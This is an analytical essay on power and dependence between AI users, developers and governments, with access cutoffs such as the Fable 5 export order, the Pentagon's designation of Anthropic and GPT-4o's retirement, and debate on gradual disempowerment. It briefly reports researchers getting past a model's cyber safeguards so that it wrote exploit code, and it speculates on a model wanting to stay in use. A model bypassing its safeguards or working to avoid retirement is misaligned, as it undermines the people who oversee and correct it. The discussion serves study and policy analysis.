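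The review found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss among clinicians. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) examined the question with a prospective trial, in which researchers plan the comparison before collecting the data. They included doctors with different levels of experience. Experience matters because an expert who loses a skill may recover it with practice, while a trainee who always works with the software may never acquire it and would have to learn from the beginning.

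Programming students are closer to the trainee's position. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who did not. On one task, the students without ChatGPT worked for an average of 11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9 minutes for those who used it. But the students without it did better on a quiz about the material, both straight after the session and later. Just after submitting their code, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. At the second quiz, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with less step-by-step direction, similarly improved productivity but reduced understanding.

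People naturally remember less of code they did not write, and a professional may forget last month's code without becoming a worse programmer. A better test of dependence would ask both groups to complete a new task, or repair a fault in their own code, without AI. A student who can't explain her program will probably need an assistant to fix it, so each task she hands over makes the next one harder to do alone.

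None of this shows that a particular company has gained power. A doctor who has become worse at spotting disease without AI needs detection software, but perhaps not this vendor's, and the student can take her broken program to any chatbot. Both have come to depend more on AI in general, which gives one company leverage only if something also ties them to its product.

### Government AI for a dollar

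The debate over such ties is most active in US government purchasing. In August 2025, GSA arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Garland points out that the 3.4 million users who gained access slightly outnumber the estimated federal workforce. The total may count some people twice if their agencies ordered from more than one company, and it doesn't show how many of them use AI for anything important.

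Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, filed protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. He argued that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". They covered the companies' own chat products but generally left out programming interfaces, which let an agency connect its own software to a model. With those interfaces, an agency could build one system that sends each request to whichever company's model suits it. GAO dismissed the protests in December for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the deals lock anyone in.

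Garland agrees with Chaillan and cites spending on older software as a warning. In April 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract for Microsoft products worth $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year, which he describes as what a $1 deal might become after 30 years. The comparison shows how large a bill can grow, but not how much of it comes from lock-in, since the department also gets a lot of software for its money.

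He also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the AI industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing. He calculates that if software buyers worldwide shared that cost in proportion to their spending, the federal government's $20 billion annual software bill would double. In Emerson's theory, however, a company that badly needs revenue depends more on its customers, which weakens its power to raise prices. Prices would rise only if customers had no better alternative.

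Government agencies can currently switch suppliers, since several companies made nearly free offers at once. An agency that has used only a chat window could probably change to another within weeks. The offers leave out programming interfaces, which may even limit lock-in for now by making it harder for agencies to build important systems on the cheap products. The greater risk comes later, when an agency that has grown used to one company's assistant pays the same company to build something larger.

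Garland predicts that staff will also grow fond of their assistants, and that this "emotional incumbency" will make agencies reluctant to switch. There is little evidence for this yet. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe emotional attachment in 4,150 conversations in their sample, many of them with people who treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. Those people were consumers, and civil servants who use an assistant to summarise regulations may not become attached in the same way.

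### What a customer leaves behind

Garland's stronger argument is that when an agency changes vendors, it can easily copy its documents and chats, but not a model that the vendor has adjusted to its work or the agents it has set up with the vendor's tools. He compares these to car parts that fit only one chassis. This goes a little too far, because an agency that kept the examples used to adjust the model could use them to adjust a rival's, and it could rebuild a search index from the original documents. This would take time and money, which Emerson thought people should take into account when they count an alternative as available.

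The customer also leaves behind a shared history, the subject of *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships*. People forget most of their routine conversations within days or weeks, while an AI service can store them all, search them and find patterns across them. Both sides had the information at first, but only the service can still retrieve it. The paper distinguishes this from the familiar problem of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The gap widens with each conversation, even if the company never misuses what it has stored.

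In one of its examples, an assistant that gives financial advice reminds a user that last year she regretted her impulsive purchases in January, and suggests returning to the budgeting rule they discussed. A new assistant could not have given this useful reminder. In another, a user disputes a refused loan, and the company can quote their old conversations while the user has no record to answer with.

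An invented example puts a price on this kind of advantage. Suppose an assistant that knows an office's past work saves each employee 5 hours a week. A rival's assistant would save 2 hours in the first week and catch up steadily over ten weeks. The shortfall starts at 3 hours a week and shrinks to nothing, so changing costs each employee about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 10 = 15 \text{ hours}$$

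At $40 an hour, that is $600 each, or $600,000 for an office of 1,000 people. If the rival charges the same price, the current provider could add almost $600,000 to the bill over the contract before leaving would save the office money. If the office could transfer its history and the rival caught up in two weeks, the figure would fall to $120,000.

The paper proposes that memory matters most in long, high-stakes relationships and when one assistant covers several parts of a person's life. It expects less harm where users can see and delete what the system has stored, or where the law lets them take their data elsewhere. These are hypotheses, not findings. The right to delete also seems less useful than the right to transfer for reducing the company's leverage. A user who deletes her history keeps it from the company, but she also loses the data that would have made a rival's assistant useful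 to her.

### A country without the newest models

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the British cabinet had asked the business department to estimate the damage to the economy if Britain lost access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays the report, officials also asked about the risks to cybersecurity. The request followed a US order in June that blocked foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The newspaper's sources expected the work to take weeks, but no estimate appears to have been published.

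The answer will depend heavily on which AI models, if any, the department assumes Britain would still have. Suppose this year's model saves an analyst 6 hours a week and last year's saves 5. Without the newest model, the analyst would lose 1 hour a week. Without any AI, the analyst would lose 6, or more if they had forgotten how to work without it. A small estimated loss from going without the newest models would therefore be no evidence that Britain could manage without AI. The gap between the two models may matter more in cybersecurity, where a defender with last year's model could face an attacker with this year's.

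On 7 July 2026, Kenneth Tiong, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked whether the country needed continued access to the most advanced AI models and, if not, how far behind it could acceptably fall. The digital ministry replied that such access was helpful for specific uses, such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026). If a country could work well with year-old models, losing access to new ones for less than a year would do it little harm, provided it could still run the old ones.

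A British firm that downloads a model to protect itself from an American AI company could still be running it on an American company's machines. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world total, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

The British government also relies on AI developers for knowledge about their systems. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, but that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long an arrangement would last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports no organisation outside the United States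 had access to one of Anthropic's newest models in September. An ordinary user who loses access to one model can try another, but a tester needs access to that particular model to find out whether it is dangerous.

### Missing measurements

Data are scarcest on how long people take to recover their skills after they stop using AI. The Polish comparison covers two three-month periods, so it can't show whether the doctors' detection rate would return to 28% after two weeks without the software or never return. Researchers could measure this by having some doctors stop using the software and recording their results each month, but they would need many more patients. With 1,443 examinations, the uncertainty in the Polish result was about 4.5 percentage points either way. Halving it would take roughly four times as many, or nearly 6,000, for each monthly comparison.

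Researchers lack an estimate of the share of chatbot users who would struggle without AI, as opposed to the share of conversations in which someone mentions struggling without it. AI companies could follow consenting users over several months and count each person once. They could then ask some of these users to go a week without AI, and compare how they managed with what they had predicted. Independent researchers would have to take part, because a company has mixed motives for finding out how hard its customers would find it to leave.

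Firms could learn what they would lose without an AI system by withdrawing it from a few randomly chosen teams and timing their work. Outages provide some of this information without an experiment, if anyone records what stopped, but they usually end within hours, so they can't show what a firm could rebuild in six months. In Britain, the AI Economics Institute could collect the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* gives it the job of developing data and measures of AI's economic effects, and it could ask firms which tasks they can still do without AI and when they last tried.

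For the American deals, GSA could publish how many of the 3.4 million users log in each week, and which agency procedures no longer have a version that works without AI. It could also pay for a trial move of one working system to a rival and publish the cost. When the cheap offers end, the most useful figure will be the gap between the current provider's renewal price and a rival's bid for the same work. If agencies pay much more to stay, and the two products are about equally good, that gap is a fair estimate of what leaving would cost them.

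## What happened when access to an AI system was cut off?

An agency can estimate the cost of leaving its AI provider by comparing renewal prices, but other customers learned it when someone else ended their access. In four cases between August 2025 and August 2026, the US government or an AI company cut off people's access to an AI system or gave notice that it would. The cases differ in who depended on whom, what each side could withhold, and who gave way.

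### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of organisations that defend software and infrastructure could use it. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got round Fable's safeguards by prompting it to find weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary.

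Both sides agree that on Friday 12 June the government asked Anthropic to act before it issued any order, but their accounts of the request differ. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a company source said that an official called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

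Reports also differ on what the order required. Gulf News' *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access* describes it as restricting Fable to US citizens. The key sentence, which News Times (2026) reproduces from a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Read literally, this didn't stop Americans in the US from using them. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

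The government didn't run the models, so it relied on Anthropic to switch them off. Its power over the company came from the criminal and civil penalties threatened in the letter if Anthropic refused. Anthropic depended on the government only in the broad sense that also covers Weber's slaves.

The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over such access. Anthropic still complied the same evening. A threat can work even if a court would have rejected it, provided that complying seems better than challenging it.

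The stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The jailbreak may not have been the only cause, since Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

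Fable had been on sale for only three days when access was cut off, so users had not forgotten how to work without it. The analyst in the British example would have lost about 2.6 hours over those 18 days using an older model, compared with 15.4 hours without any AI. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers.

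One customer, Legion LegalTech, said its loss was far worse and sued the government. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a firm could never regain competitive ground lost during the suspension. Legion's competitors lost the models on the same evening, which weakens this argument. Only those who relied on another developer's best model could have pulled ahead. The suit ended once access returned, so no court assessed the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute had a clearer loss, because it was in the middle of testing the models.

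Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed approved organisations on a list to use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic gave up more than the government did. It promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for future releases. It also offered officials earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so some of the burden fell on users who had no part in the talks.

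The government also compromised a little. Press accounts during the dispute said that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible, but the government settled for less. Lutnick's letter still allows the department to reimpose controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides no hearing or appeal. The law firm represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but the sentence it quotes from the letter does leave the decision to the department.

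OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, without a public order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company thought optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This looks like Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that argued. It may also have agreed for other reasons, such as sharing the government's worries or wanting its goodwill.

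### The Pentagon and two limits

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In letters dated 3 March 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, the first time an American company had received that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The label allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

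The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's technology after declaring it a risk. Its deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities was 30 September, almost seven months after the letters. Large organisations are often slow, but a customer with a ready replacement would hardly need that long. The Next Web reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Mythos.

In Emerson's theory, needing a supplier and labelling it a danger go together, though people have called this contradictory, because only a customer that relies on a supplier has much to fear from its refusal. The Pentagon made roughly this argument in court. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises two pieces of the Pentagon's evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and a possible military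 operation would, by Anthropic's account, have broken the company's terms of use. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Two courts ruled differently on the label under different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one version. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. The majority thought the label resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy.

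The appeals court also held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in National Law Review, describes the test as whether a supplier could deny or limit functions that the government thinks it needs. This test is close to Emerson's view of power, but it covers a great many companies, since most software comes with terms of use. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

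The courts disagreed about motive, which bears on whether the label was a punishment. If a contractor builds Claude into a weapons system, the Pentagon depends on Claude indirectly, so removing it from contractors' military work reduces the Pentagon's exposure. That does not as easily explain why every other federal agency had to stop using the company's models, since the Pentagon's dependence was no reason to bar Claude from, say, the Department of Agriculture.

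Neither side has given way on the two limits. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, and the California injunction still blocks the other version of the label. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, as investors valued the company at $965 billion by June. Losing the contractors' business could cost it more, and in April the appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm during the case.

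### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding assistant that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave SpaceX notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. A clause in the contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that OpenAI can't be confident SpaceX will keep to its terms, because Musk's companies have broken contracts before. It adds that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

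Cursor's users lost a supplier because their assistant's maker had a new owner, although neither the product nor their need for it had changed.

Cursor's users have fairly good alternatives, and they have 76 days from the notice to adjust. Programmers with their own OpenAI accounts can use them to keep working with its supported models in Cursor, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor also offers other developers' models, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX said in June it had been training a model with Cursor for months. However, the notice period is less generous than it looks, because OpenAI also said it would not give Cursor future models. From the day OpenAI released its next model, Astra, Cursor's users would have older OpenAI models than users of Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

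IDC, a market research company, sees the withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthens Codex. This explanation and OpenAI's stated reason can both be true. OpenAI withdrew without publicly asking for anything in return for restoring access. It gives up Cursor's payments and whatever influence it had over Cursor as a supplier, though some of Cursor's users may become its direct customers.

It is unclear whether anyone has made a concession. SpaceX kept the company it had bought. OpenAI kept its cutoff date and offered to let Cursor choose an earlier one. The programmers may have to open another account or switch models or tools.

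### Users who wanted an old model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warm manner and described its removal as losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying users could have it back. He later wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on in their work.

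These users depended on one particular model. GPT-5 was better at many tasks, but it was a poor substitute if a user wanted GPT-4o's way of talking. A novelist who has used one model for a year to write a character's dialogue can have the same difficulty without being emotionally attached to it.

Users could also withhold money and good publicity from OpenAI. They could cancel their subscriptions and complain in public during the week of a major launch, when the company badly wanted good publicity. Restoring the model took some computing power and caused OpenAI a little embarrassment. The company also gained, because free users who missed GPT-4o now had a reason to pay for it.

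In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people cared, because the total includes free users, who could no longer choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people, although the number of daily users is smaller. But the figure does help explain why the second protest failed. The remaining users were probably as attached as ever, and perhaps more so, since less committed users had stopped using GPT-4o. In Emerson's terms, they still depended heavily on OpenAI, but it depended less on them.

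Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it running for another six months, though the model had not asked to stay. It could pass Abizadeh's test for power only if it had preferences, and nobody has shown that it did. If a model did want to stay in use, this kind of attachment would help it do so without having to threaten anyone.

### Providers, states and models

| Case | Who depended on whom | Alternatives | Who could withhold | What they demanded | Who gave way |
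|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Users on Anthropic, and Anthropic on the US government's permission | Older and rival models for most users, none for official testers | The government, through Anthropic | The government wanted the bypass fixed or the models withdrawn | Mostly Anthropic |
| Claude at the Pentagon, from early 2026 | The Pentagon on Claude, and Anthropic on government business | Rival models, after months of replacement work; other customers for Anthropic | Both | The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses, and Anthropic wanted two exceptions | Neither so far |
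| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Cursor and its users on OpenAI | Other models, or users' own OpenAI accounts | OpenAI | Nothing publicly | Nobody clearly |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026 | Attached users on one model, and OpenAI on its subscribers | Newer models that lacked what these users valued | OpenAI, though users could cancel | Users wanted the model back | OpenAI in 2025, the users in 2026 |

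A provider can cut off customers without having a dispute with them. OpenAI cut off Cursor over a dispute with Cursor's new owner, and it withdrew GPT-4o as part of a product launch. The harm depends partly on how much notice customers get. GPT-4o users got none in August 2025 and two weeks in 2026, while Cursor got 76 days because its contract provided for it. Ordinary subscribers rarely have a contract that promises to keep a particular model available.

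Switching providers does less to reduce dependence on a state than dependence on a company. Suppose a German manufacturer uses Claude and keeps ChatGPT and Gemini as fallbacks. It is well protected against a dispute with Anthropic or a failure there. But all three companies are American, so the US government could cut off access to all of them at once with an order like the one in June. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan, and companies elsewhere began planning for it.

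The American government's power still varied with what it could threaten. In the dispute over the Pentagon contract, the government could take away its own business and its contractors' military work, and Anthropic kept its two limits. In June it threatened penalties for providing the models to any foreigner anywhere, and Anthropic gave way within hours. The two disputes were only months apart, but Anthropic may have cared more about its two limits than about keeping Fable on sale, so the difference in threats may not fully explain the different outcomes.

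Most people who lost access to a single model could manage without it, except testers who had to examine that model and people who valued its particular character. None of the models demanded anything of anyone, but Claude's refusals at one agency became evidence in court. The judges treated a model's refusal as a reason for the Pentagon to avoid the company that trained it.

These cases became public because somebody refused, sued or protested. A firm that quietly accepts a higher price because it can't leave doesn't make the news, so the cases probably exaggerate how often dependent customers resist. We can also learn little from them about dependence on AI in general, because in all four, people could switch to another AI system the same day and nobody had to find out how well they could work without one.

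## Do institutions and AI developers still depend on people?

OpenAI needed GPT-4o's remaining users less when it retired the model for good than when it gave in to user demands in 2025.

A power advantage is the difference between two dependences, so it can grow when the stronger side needs the weaker side less, as well as when the weaker side needs the stronger side more. In an invented example, citizens depend on the state at 6 on a scale of 0 to 10, for courts, pensions and protection. The state depends on them at 5, for taxes, soldiers, clerks and a general willingness to obey the law, so its advantage is 6 − 5 = 1. Then AI systems take over most of the work, and the state gets its revenue by taxing the companies that own them. Its dependence on citizens falls to 1, and its advantage rises to 6 − 1 = 5.

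The state provides no new services, and citizens need its courts and pensions as much as before, so in Emerson's terms its power over them is still 6. Their power over it has fallen from 5 to 1, because strikes and unpaid taxes would now do less harm to a government that wanted to cut pensions.

### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need human labour and thought to function, so one that neglects people too badly eventually breaks down. The authors suspect this need matters more than we realise, because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI removes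 this need, deliberate steering should weaken too, since strikers have little to withhold if a machine can do their jobs.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Firms and governments adopt AI because it helps them and because those that hold back fall behind their rivals.

People supply most of the work in the economy and do most of the buying. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour receives about 60% of American output, and consumer spending amounts to about 70% of it. Most people can buy things only because they earn wages, which they would lose if AI did the work. Firms would also hand over decisions about investment and suppliers to AI, since waiting for human approval might make them too slow. Some of the change would come early, because people have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to take over.

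People could lose influence over the economy while growing richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70. AI raises output to 500, and households living on savings and benefits buy 100. They are better off, but they now buy 20% of output instead of 70%, so they have less influence over what is produced. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until necessities become hard to afford.

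The argument about culture is that ideas and customs have always needed people to keep them going. A recipe survives if people cook it and teach it to others. Harmful customs can spread too, but those that ruin a community tend to disappear with it. Once AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy people to pass it on.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. A pattern can therefore pass from one model to another, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining. Emerson's equations also fit culture badly, since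 a culture cannot withhold anything from anyone. The paper's claim is about which ideas survive, and it could be true even if nobody gained leverage.

States fit the equations much better. Kulveit and colleagues describe three things that citizens contribute to them:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If it lives on taxing AI companies, it has less reason to.
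- **Security.** Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove many of the people who might refuse.
- **Law.** Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, there is less room for discretion, and people may need an AI system just to understand their rights.

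The claim about security assumes that the machines obey. As the dispute over Claude at the Pentagon showed, a developer may build a model that declines some orders, so some refusals could survive automation. But the power to refuse would move from thousands of soldiers to whoever trains the model, and a government could look for a more compliant supplier.

Ministers in a democracy also depend on people for votes, however little the state relies on workers for tax revenue, and AI doesn't automatically reduce that dependence. But elections matter only if losers leave office, and they leave partly because officials and soldiers would not obey them if they stayed. Elections are therefore safer while the state also needs people for other things.

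### States that live on oil

The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from selling oil or other resources abroad. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as having become more independent of their citizens. People who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison in arguing for a tax on AI use. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That claim is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have long spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But a well-paid population with little say in government fits the theory at least as well as a poor one, because the theory predicts that these states can ignore their citizens,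 and some may still choose to be generous.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that oil money may hinder democracy from developing without destroying an established one, which would be reassuring for the rich democracies where AI revenue is likely to arrive first. But Norway kept taxing its workers heavily, so its government continued to depend on them. No established democracy has yet gone through a fall from 5 to 1.

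Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend more on the state just as it came to depend less on them. If citizens' dependence rose from 6 to 9 because the state now paid for their food and rent, the state's advantage would be 8 instead of 5. The payments might still be worth having, but they would move the problem from the economy to the state, and people would have to trust the state more.

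### The objection that some people would keep power

Tom Davidson studies the risk that AI will help small groups seize power. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that AI could leave most people with little influence but doubts that this would happen to everyone. He finds the argument convincing only if it involves misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want from it, or ends with power in a few human hands. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

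His economic argument is that wages don't disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, because developers can quickly make more copies. Governments could also tax what the systems earn. People who own capital could have AI invest it for them and stay rich without working.

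Davidson asks how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power, since they are few enough to negotiate with one another and could ask a truthful AI adviser where events were heading. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI really serves people, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

He then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, so developers gradually stop offering ones that are truthful about awkward subjects. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the idea that AI systems deserve to inherit the world. Those who object use AI less and fall behind. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such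 a large change in culture was unlikely.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on what "aligned" means. He agreed that the danger would go away if AI worked out and carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But he thinks it remains if AI merely "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts tolerably well. He also thinks that formal control can outlast real control. Britain's tax office is still named after the King, and monarchs once had a good deal of say over the revenue, but the King no longer decides how to spend it.

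Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power so quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That is a good objection to the idea that power slips away unnoticed, but the history does fit Emerson's theory. Charles had the formal power to rule, but he recalled Parliament in 1640 because he couldn't otherwise pay for a war, and Parliament used that need against him. The comparison supports Kulveit's argument only if AI systems, or whoever controls them, can likewise withhold something that rulers need.

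Kulveit replied that if a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it produces. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards a personal dictatorship, which is roughly what Davidson predicted. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice and change the system's goals. Another co-author answered that leaders may notice and accept it, taking a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI have control afterwards. Leaders who refused this bargain might lose out to rivals who took it.

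On capital, Kulveit argued that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson replied that this is already true today. A co-author answered that people who lose their savings can normally still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems to me the best reply in the exchange, because it is about alternatives. People can fall back on wages if they lose their property, so if AI takes away those wages, the same theft does far more harm.

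Davidson suggested giving everyone a sum from AI taxes and requiring them to invest it and live on the interest, so that their income would not depend on a yearly government decision. This would be better than an annual benefit, though a government that could ignore its citizens might also take the investments.

For most citizens, it makes little difference whether a few people or nobody keeps control, because their state's dependence on them would be 1 in either case. The distinction matters more for deciding how to respond. A company or a government can be sued, voted out or overthrown, but if the change is a drift that nobody controls, there is no one to confront.

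Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because gradual problems become easier to see as they develop, and better AI could help solve them. People will know more in ten years, but if the state's need for them is falling, they will also have less bargaining power. Waiting therefore makes sense only if what they learn is worth more than the bargaining power they lose.

### What AI developers still need

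*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts like Kulveit's assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people's role shrinks. That assumption is safe only if developers can do without whatever people stop providing, and at present they need a great deal from people.

| What developers need | Who could withhold it | How easily developers could replace it |
|---|---|---|
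| Advanced chips | A few designers and manufacturers, and the governments that regulate them | Very hard, since a new factory takes years |
| Electricity and data centres | Utilities, landlords, local authorities | Possible elsewhere, but slow |
| Maintenance | Technicians | One technician easily, all of them at once hardly at all |
| Revenue and investment | Customers and investors | Depends on how much each one pays |
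| Legal permission | Governments | No substitute inside the country |
| New human writing and expert judgement | Publishers, specialists, the public | Uncertain |
| Research and engineering staff | Employees | Getting easier, as AI does more of the work |

These are needs for people in one sense, because people make the chips and repair the cooling systems. But a data centre's electricians, like the slaves Weber described though to a milder degree, are indispensable as a group but replaceable individually. Most of the leverage in the table belongs to firms and governments. A chip manufacturer can put pressure on an AI developer by withholding chips, while a clerk replaced by the developer's model has no such leverage, even though the developer depends on people in general as much as ever.

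AI developers need human writing, but this gives most writers little leverage. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers may largely use up the supply of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continue. It also cites research showing that models degrade if developers train them indiscriminately on other models' output. So developers need people to keep writing. But writers can't easily take back what developers have already copied, and those who could withhold new writing are numerous and mostly publish for reasons other than supplying AI developers. A newspaper with a large archive behind a paywall has more leverage.

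The same paper argues that AI's visible output hides its reliance on people who review that output, train new staff and know how an institution works. If so, a firm that dismisses too many of them will get worse results from its AI. The firm would still depend on such people but might have nobody left to rehire.

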